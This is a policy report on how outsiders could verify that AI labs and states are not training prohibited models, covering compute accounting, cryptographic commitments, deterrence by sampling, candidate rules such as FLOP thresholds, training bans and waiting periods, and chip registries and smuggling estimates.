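# How to verify that an AI lab is not training prohibited models, and what trusted hardware can contribute

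## What has to be proved, and to whom

AI training verification means checking, from outside an organization, whether its computers are training AI models that it has promised not to train or that a government has forbidden. The owner of the computers is the *prover*, because it must show that it follows the rule. The *verifier* is the party that wants this assurance without relying on the prover's word. The verifier may be a rival company, a government or a foreign state, and how hard verification is depends a good deal on which.

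In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders said that AI development needs to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The New York State Assembly (2026) posted a statement that month calling on all the leading laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify. A company that wanted to cheat on such a deal would have money and excellent engineers, but its employees could quit and talk, and its suppliers would know how many chips they had sold it. The deal can require each company to admit an auditor, and a court can award damages if one refuses.

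A government checking a company starts from a stronger position, because it can demand documents, send inspectors and prosecute those who lie. The US government already restricts what laboratories release. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). In December, the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of models that companies use internally, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). These reports would still be the companies' own accounts, and checking them against what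 the companies' computers did would be a separate task.

When both sides are states, no court can compel either one, and each government decides who crosses its border. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government colluding with all its domestic companies and the verifier hopes to use inspections to steal the prover's secrets. A government acting as prover can command chipmakers and silence witnesses. Two American companies might settle a dispute with a signed statement from the chip's manufacturer, but Beijing has little reason to accept one from an American manufacturer.

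The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But in mid-November, a planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA (*US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Their presidents then agreed that humans should control major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

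### Training and inference on the same chips

A modern AI model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. *Training* is computation that changes the weights, and *inference* is computation that uses them to produce answers without changing them.

Training proceeds in steps. Each step begins with the *forward pass*, in which the chips run a batch of examples, usually stretches of text, through the model with its current weights to predict, for example, the next word in each passage. They compare the predictions with the actual next words to calculate an error called the *loss*. In the *backward pass*, they go through the same calculation in reverse to find, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These numbers are the *gradients*. A large run splits every batch across thousands of chips, so each chip first has gradients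 only for its own examples. The chips exchange these over fast cables and average them. Finally, in the *update*, they move every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has one weight, equal to 2, and predicts the weight times the input. For an input of 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is the square of the difference, the loss is 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. Subtracting one hundredth of the gradient raises the weight to 2.18. The model then predicts 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05.

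Inference consists only of forward passes. The model produces one word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and runs again, with no gradients to exchange. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of cryptographic proofs for AI, a proof of inference certifies forward passes, while a proof of every training step must also certify the backward pass and the update.

The same hardware can both train a model and run one. Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI companies buy are good at this. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that GPUs carry out the same few operations on many pieces of data at once. As a remedy, the paper considers a chip with one model's weights fused into the metal, which could only run that model. Such a chip is possible in theory, but it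 would need its own manufacturing process, and companies change their models too often for it to suit them.

A verifier who counts the GPUs in a building still does not know what they are being used for. Running workloads do leave physical traces, because training repeats the same cycle at regular intervals. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector that looks for this pattern in a data center's power draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current while it idled, trained and ran inference, and could distinguish training from the other two. Some work, such as reinforcement learning, combines inference and training. The model trains on its own scored attempts at a task, which the chips produce by ordinary inference. Only the gradient computations and weight updates that follow identify the process as training.

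### Accounting for every chip-hour

A laboratory can prove that it trained a particular model by producing the records of the run. Proving that it is not training is harder, because the claim covers all of its chips at all times. Even if all its inference records are accurate, it could have done a training run that left no record. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) therefore lists measures to account for undeclared computation as part of any scheme meant to show that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models.

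*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual answer, *compute accounting*. The developer shows that none of its recorded work contributed to a forbidden run, and that this work accounts for the total capacity of its data centers. If both are true, the chips had no capacity left for a forbidden run.

Suppose a lab owns 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its inference records cover 6.48 million, the remaining 720,000 are equal to 1,000 chips running all month. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for converting this into floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit researchers use to measure the size of a training run: peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips. For chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second that achieve 40% of it, the unaccounted-for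 time comes to about 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times the usual estimate for training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020).

Utilization is the hardest factor for the verifier to check. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their peak, and the prover knows far better than the verifier how close they came. If a laboratory records a chip as fully occupied with inference when the inference used only half of the chip's capacity, the chip-hours add up but the operations do not. The paper's cross-check against billed hours would catch missing hours, but not this. Chips or chip time that the verifier does not know about are called *hidden compute*, and a laboratory can disguise some of it as ordinary inefficiency.

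### Accuracy, compliance and completeness

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the verifier's task into checks on the computing that a prover declares and checks for computing that it does not declare. Their division yields three questions that any scheme has to answer:

- *Accuracy*: did the declared work happen as the prover described it?
- *Compliance*: does that work, if the description is true, keep the rule?
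- *Completeness*: is anything missing, whether spare time on known chips or a whole data center that nobody declared?

A lab might declare that 10,000 chips spent October serving one approved model to customers. The declaration is inaccurate if 3,000 of them were doing something else. If the records are accurate but the model was never approved, the lab has openly broken the rule. Even if the records are accurate and the model was approved, the lab may have another 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse.

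A method that answers one question often assumes the answer to another. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reads a trusted power meter and checks whether the reading fits the declared work. The analysis has to assume that the declared work really ran, since a meter cannot confirm it. If the prover invented some of that work, the electricity attributed to it could have powered training instead. To establish that the declarations are complete, the verifier therefore also needs some way to test individual declarations for accuracy, for example by rerunning a sample of the work.

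According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers. The brief lists the amount of computing, and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders could check now or soon. Rules about whether and how much a laboratory trains are therefore easier to verify than rules about the properties of the models themselves.

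Answering any of the three questions takes evidence that the prover most wants to hide. A complete record of a laboratory's work would contain its weights, code, training data and customers' conversations, and in Cankaya's worst case the verifier's aim is to obtain them. Even the location and size of a data center can give away strategic information, a problem that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". But a prover that chooses what to reveal can leave out the violation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers on how to get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or machines. Some proposals put the checking software inside an enclave, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which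 establish a statement without revealing anything else, but Gloria Z notes that these slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

### Commitments

Most of the proposals use a *commitment*, which fixes the prover's records now so that the verifier can check them later without seeing them in the meantime. A commitment relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Anyone can compute a file's hash, but nobody has a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to construct two files with the same hash. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3 and differs throughout.

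A laboratory could write a log entry every evening, such as "October 14, chips 1 to 4,000, inference, model M", and send the verifier only the hash. In December the verifier asks for the October 14 entry, hashes it and compares the result with the hash received in October. If the laboratory has changed even one character since then, the two will not match. Because such an entry is predictable, the verifier could discover it early by hashing likely guesses until one matched. To prevent this, the laboratory adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and later hands over the number with the entry.

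The same method works for records too large to inspect in full. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to the entire trace of a computation and then opens a few entries. Cankaya's system sends the verifier signed hashes of the evidence from a data center's cables, and the verifier later challenges the prover on a random subset. The prover has to commit before it learns which entries the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could make only those entries look right.

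A commitment stops the prover from changing a log later, but the log may be false, so the verifier still has to check whether it is accurate.

### Cheats who fear being caught

Checking a random sample leaves most of the work unchecked. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of cheat the verifier faces, and the standard account of this comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* defines a *covert adversary* as one that will cheat in any way available but does not want to be caught. Cryptographers had mostly studied two other kinds of dishonest party. One follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, which is too mild an assumption for business or diplomacy. The other will do anything at all, and protocols that protect against it are inefficient.

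The guarantee is measured by the *deterrence factor*, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. In the basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens one at random to see whether it is genuine. A single bad copy has an even chance of discovery, so the factor is 1/2. With ten copies, all but one of them opened, it rises to 9/10, though cheating can still succeed. The factor has to be a probability per attempt, because a party that cheats in one round out of a hundred can be caught in at most that one round.

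Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements and states the condition for deterrence: the probability of detection times the cost of being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $2 billion to a company, and exposure would cost it $10 billion in penalties and lost business. Cheating then loses money on average if the probability of detection is above 20%. If exposure costs $40 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. If the run is worth $12 billion and exposure costs $10 billion, the company gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

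This arithmetic assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after exposure. If the verifier catches the run early enough to stop it, the cheat loses the gain too, so a lower probability of detection is enough to deter it. The condition becomes p × cost > (1 − p) × gain, where p is the probability of detection, and the $12 billion run has an expected loss once p exceeds about 55%.

Sampling works well under these conditions. If the verifier checks 1% of all records at random and a forbidden run leaves 100 false ones, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 false records, it is above 99%. Large training runs take a long time on many chips, so a prover that disguises one as inference has to falsify many records. Cankaya makes the general point that a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, unlike an open attacker, which can fail any number of times.

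A state can lower its risk of being caught by building a replica of the monitoring system, rehearsing in secret, and attempting only what has worked there, as Cankaya concedes. A cheat may also try to explain away a discrepancy. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that this apparent noise can give a prover plausible deniability, although it concludes that modern software can reproduce results exactly when the verifier knows the relevant settings. The threat of detection therefore deters cheating only to the extent that the verifier can show a mismatch was not an accident.

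The condition is hardest to meet between states. A company can roughly estimate its fines, but a government that believes a secret model would give it a lasting military advantage may value that advantage above any penalty its rivals could impose. Gloria Z adds that a government is more tempted to cheat if it suspects the others are already cheating.

### Late 2026

These questions became pressing on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints its argument that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated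 slowdown. The 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi stresses that they did not ask for a slowdown now.

The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a situation in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Verification offers a way out, because a lab or state that can see its rival's restraint can make its own conditional on it. People who are undecided about slowing down can also support verification. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still want verification technology developed faster, because a government cannot improvise it when the need arises.

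Verification systems so far are small. Amodo, the hardware firm that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot system that records traffic and reruns work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures along with its successes. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or stress-tested.

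Forecasts vary widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board asked experts about verification hardware for use between states, and their answers ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. According to David (in Somerville), in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), the tools were not ready to deploy as of December 1, 2026. He writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that working verification would let the owners turn them back on.

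## Write a rule that can be checked

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that the US congressman Greg Casar wrote in November 2026, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." No inspector could enforce that ban as written, because there is no agreed test for whether humans can control a model, and a model would have to exist before it could fail one.

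Rule writers therefore replace the actual aim with something that leaves evidence, such as a number of operations or a date. Baker and colleagues point out that the party being checked may comply with a technical rule while the policy behind it fails. A laboratory could keep every training run below an agreed size and still build a dangerous model if it found a better algorithm.

The choice of rule also affects how much new equipment the verifier needs. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares several possible agreements and concludes that states could verify some with existing hardware, while others would require major investment. Recent proposals contain four main kinds of rule.

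| Rule | Evidence of a breach | Legitimate work it stops | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a FLOP threshold | Chip-hours that add up to a larger run | Large models of any kind, unless exempt | Better algorithms get stronger models out of the same FLOP |
| No training at all | Any change to a model's weights, or an unapproved model running | Fine-tuning, safety repairs, small scientific models | A hidden run needs fewer chips each year |
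| A cap on research's share of computing | Job records that exceed the share | Nothing outright, but all such research slows | The allowance grows with the company's stock of chips |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Records of the model doing development work too early | Some useful research, for the length of the wait | It takes up more of the cycle as new models come faster |

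### A limit on the size of training runs

Models have generally become more capable as developers used more computing to train them, so regulators can use training FLOP as a rough measure of capability and exempt smaller developers. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, researchers have argued fiercely over how well this works, but compute thresholds became important because there was no viable alternative.

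Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, built a draft treaty around such thresholds. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published it in November 2025. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress toward superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft sorts training runs by size:

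- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition's authorities must approve and monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.

These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the paper's figures. People could still use existing models.

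The draft also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 is roughly as fast as the chips in the earlier example, where 1,000 chips did 10^24 FLOP in a month. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to do that much, but only 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP. Anyone who wants to break the training ban in a reasonable time therefore needs a cluster large enough for the verifier to look for.

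A FLOP count doesn't measure a model's purpose. A large weather model counts the same as a chatbot unless the drafters exempt it, and each exemption gives a cheating prover a way to mislabel a prohibited model. The MIRI draft makes exceptions for application-specific systems such as self-driving cars.

Fixed thresholds weaken over time because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the 10^24 FLOP limit took effect today and that rate continued, a legal run could match what 3 × 10^24 FLOP produces now after one year, and what 9 × 10^24 FLOP produces now after two. A model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would become legal to train after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval,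 would match a run at today's prohibited level.

Negotiators could cut the limits to a third every year to keep pace. The limit on unmonitored clusters would then fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues conclude that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable.

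Progress also comes in jumps that the average doesn't show. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would immediately reduce the compute needed to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, with little warning. The 2024 estimate may also be too low now that AI systems do much of the programming in AI research.

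For this reason, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing. It forbids work that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and it lets inspectors check that approved medium-sized runs use only permitted methods, such as those on a whitelist. If such restrictions slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, developers could not legally reach DeepSeek-R1's level for about three and a half years, instead of 15 months. But a new algorithm can begin as an idea on paper, so evidence of forbidden research has to come from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. The MIRI draft argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

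People disagree about how much a compute limit would slow the search for better algorithms. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan, one reader argued that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, because researchers have to test ideas at scale. If that is right, a cap on chips would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes its threshold less effective, but the commenter did not explain how they arrived at the figure.

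A training limit also misses abilities that a model gains from computation during use. A model often does better on a hard problem when it works through many more intermediate steps before answering. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* calculates that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model.

### A ban on all training

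If the limit is zero, the verifier no longer has to estimate the size of a training run. Lui calls this *inference-only verification*. A single weight update on monitored chips would be a breach, and so would running a model not on the permitted list.

The rule would burden ordinary users of AI. A bank could not retrain its fraud detector on this year's frauds. A developer that found its model helping hackers could filter the model's answers or withdraw it, but could not train the behavior out.

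In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building such a ban into hardware. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make chips suited only to inference. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group add that internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for research.

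They concede that nobody may be able to detect a person who trains a small model on one computer. But they argue that a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and an evader would have to disguise what all of them were doing. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient, and the group says that the length of a pause depends on how fast that happens. If a secret run needs 200,000 chips today and that number falls threefold each year, the same run would need about 7,400 chips after three years and about 800 after five.

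### A cap on research's share of computing

A government might want companies to keep training models but spend less on making them more capable. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also includes limits on companies' computing in what it considers the most representative form of slowdown.

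The simplest rule that can be checked is a cap on the percentage of chip time used for capability research. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a 30% cap would allow 21.6 million. The company would have to log every job and label its purpose, and the labels are the weak point. Suppose a team trains 20 small models to find out whether filtering the data removes knowledge of biological weapons. The team can also use those runs to learn which data make a model better at reasoning, and the chips do identical work whichever result the team wanted.

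An auditor with access to plans, messages and staff could judge such cases better than any instrument. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could rely on such auditors now, without waiting for new technology, by giving them comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That access would also expose the secrets each government most wants to protect from the other.

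A percentage limit only partly solves the problem of better algorithms, since each permitted chip-hour still yields more each year. The computing it permits also grows with the company. If the stock of chips doubles annually, 30% of it after two years is more computing than the whole stock today. The limit may also slow the company only slightly from the start. ChinaTalk notes that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing the last one took, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing loses less ground than one might expect. If that multiple is ten, halving the company's computing sets it back about a third of a step.

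### A wait between models

The last kind of rule concerns what a finished model does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it instead. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

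Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would apply to a model much more capable than those before it, that a qualified agency could extend it, and that safety work would be exempt. The wait is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. Amodei wants an agency to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He does not want a cap on computing, and he gives no values for the thresholds.

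Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days far too short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months if each lasted 60 to 90 days.

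To show a breach, the verifier needs the date training ended, proof that the new model is much stronger than the last, and a record of what the model did during the waiting period. All three can be disputed. A laboratory can use an unfinished version of a model while training continues, so the drafters have to say when the waiting period starts. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. A company could also release a series of small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the one before.

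Chip measurements cannot show whether the model was writing a customer's website or training code for its successor, because both involve the same kind of calculation. The verifier would have to read the requests, or at least a log of who sent them. A stricter rule that banned internal use during the wait, except by named safety teams, would be easier to check. The company would then have to explain any other internal request, whatever its content.

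The rule does not depend on FLOP, so better algorithms do not directly weaken it. If a lab produces a new generation of models every six months, the 90-day wait is half the cycle. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, the wait is longer than the rest of the work. The rule therefore restrains a lab most when development is fastest, which is also when the lab gains most by cheating.

### Where inference ends and training begins

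A rule against training must define training. A definition based on the backward pass would miss methods that don't use one. In *evolution strategies*, for example, a developer makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, runs each copy forward, scores the answers and moves the weights toward the copies that did best. "Any computation that changes the weights" is a safer definition, though it is still unclear whether it covers three common practices.

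*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples for one task. A FLOP limit has to specify whether the earlier training counts. Suppose a bank fine-tunes gpt-oss-120B with 10^20 FLOP of its own. If the total includes the model's earlier 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the bank has exceeded a limit of 10^24. If the count restarts with each run, a lab can split a run of 10^25 FLOP into eleven legal ones, each starting from the previous run's weights. A better rule might list the models that existed when the agreement began, fix each one with a commitment to its weights, and add up all later training on it.

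In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts that are produced by ordinary inference. If a project uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to generate attempts and 10^24 FLOP to learn from them, a limit that counts only weight updates covers only a tenth of its compute.

The gap is larger under a ban on all training. The laboratory could generate the attempts openly on monitored chips, which are allowed to run inference, and copy them to a secret site for the updates. The secret site would then have to do only 10^24 FLOP, which takes 1,000 chips for a month instead of 10,000. It would also have to send each new version of the model back to produce the next attempts, and a verifier who allowed only listed models would notice an unfamiliar one. The laboratory could avoid that by using only attempts from the approved model, but its own model would learn less from them as it diverged from the approved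 one.

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher can be an approved model whose weights never change. It may also belong to someone else, who sees a customer asking many questions. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, though distillation is only one of the ways they do so. The student may need much less computing than its abilities suggest, so a FLOP threshold can miss it as well.

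A rule could count as training any computation whose results later change a model's weights. This fits the policy aim much better than a rule covering only the weight updates, because it includes the attempts a model generates in reinforcement learning and the teacher's answers in distillation. It is also much harder to check. Software can look for signs of weight updates on a chip, but no measurement of a chip shows how the text it generates will be used. The verifier would have to track the data after it leaves the building or limit how much of it the prover may keep.

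### Whether to start with inference only

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors, describes "Plan A", in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The plan depends on the US and China regulating AI jointly (Scott Alexander, *Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In 2029 the two countries stop developing new models but keep running existing ones. Development resumes from 2030 to 2035, with AI limited to the level of top human experts (ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*).

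According to Lui, verification would follow the same order, starting with inference only and adding verified training later. Inference is easier to check because an inspector with a short list of approved models can rerun a sample of the recorded work and see whether it matches. To check permitted training, the inspector also has to count its FLOP, find out which methods it used and connect it with earlier runs, which reveals more of what the prover wants to keep secret. During the inference-only stage, data centers can keep earning money, which makes a pause easier for their owners to accept.

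Lui's post of December 1, 2026 warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Lui does not call it useless or argue for going straight to training verification, which would let some training continue but is "arguably more technically demanding". The political part of the warning deserves the most weight, because governments may never agree to ban all training. If they settle on a FLOP limit or a waiting period instead, tools that can only confirm an absence of training cannot show whether the parties have kept the agreement.

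Inference-only verification might also not be quick to build. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers simple measures such as unplugging cables between racks, wiping clusters periodically and recomputing a sample of outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that met the necessary thresholds and left open whether a system could be built quickly.

Plan A also needs a rule for the years after the pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how to make all computing visible to governments but contains no procedures for deciding what to allow. According to Semafor's *View*, the pause would last a couple of years. By the end of the pause, the two governments would have to agree on what training is permitted and have a working way to check it, so work on verification has to start before the inference-only stage is complete.

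## Find and count the chips

To rule out a prohibited training run, a verifier needs a list of the chips that could carry it out. MIRI's *Summary*, a digest of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, although data centers are easier to photograph. Many data centers train no AI, a cheater can split a run across several small ones, and advanced chips come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

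Verifiers can use satellite photographs, trade records and espionage without the prover's cooperation. Inspections and interviews require access to the prover's sites and staff. Location checks require chips that can identify themselves, which depends on what the manufacturer built into them.

### Records and a registry

Few companies can design or manufacture AI chips. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would order these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors into the factories.

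The auditors' counts could be used to build a *chip registry*, a list of every chip with its identity, owner and location. The verifier would start with an inventory of existing chips, add each new one as it leaves the factory, record every sale or move, and remove a chip only on proof that it was destroyed. If inspectors find fewer chips than the registry lists, the difference is the number missing.

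Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling from a nonprofit research institute, cites press reports that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The counts don't show where the other 50,000 or so chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

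Nobody publishes an inventory of the chips already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total from company revenues, chip prices, analysts' figures and press reports. It measures chips in *H100-equivalents*, meaning a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of around 1 million H100-equivalents, which it put at about 5% of the world total. That implies a total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held through 2026, the world now has about 60 million H100-equivalents, though this extrapolation could be wrong by many millions. The manufacturers' records would give a much better starting count, if the verifier could trust them.

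Sales records also become unreliable after the first sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip controls, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smugglers usually import GPUs legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

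Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations:

- The *diversion* calculation starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went astray. Epoch AI reduces this figure for allegations that may be false, then raises it on the assumption that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of the trade. The result is about 530,000.
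- The *resale* calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The result is about 700,000.

The rough agreement is encouraging, but the detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If the central estimate is right, a verifier who relied on known cases would miss most of the smuggled chips.

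A registry also has to record who uses each chip, because some users rent chips instead of owning them. Chinese companies, for example, rent time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checking where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for.

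The registry can leave out phones and home computers for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could take over in secret. That share will shrink as algorithms improve.

### Satellites, power and cooling

A verifier with no access to the prover's territory can still search for data centers. *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, a 404 Media article, describes how Epoch AI's staff use satellite images, building permits and other local documents to look for American data centers. Cooling equipment is a useful clue because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the machinery that removes it is often on the roof or beside the building.

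An analyst can estimate the number of chips from a site's power. A whole site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts, and a 140-megawatt site could hold about 100,000. But estimates from cooling equipment can be off by up to a factor of two, so the real number could be anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same building could hold considerably more computing power with them than it would with H100s.

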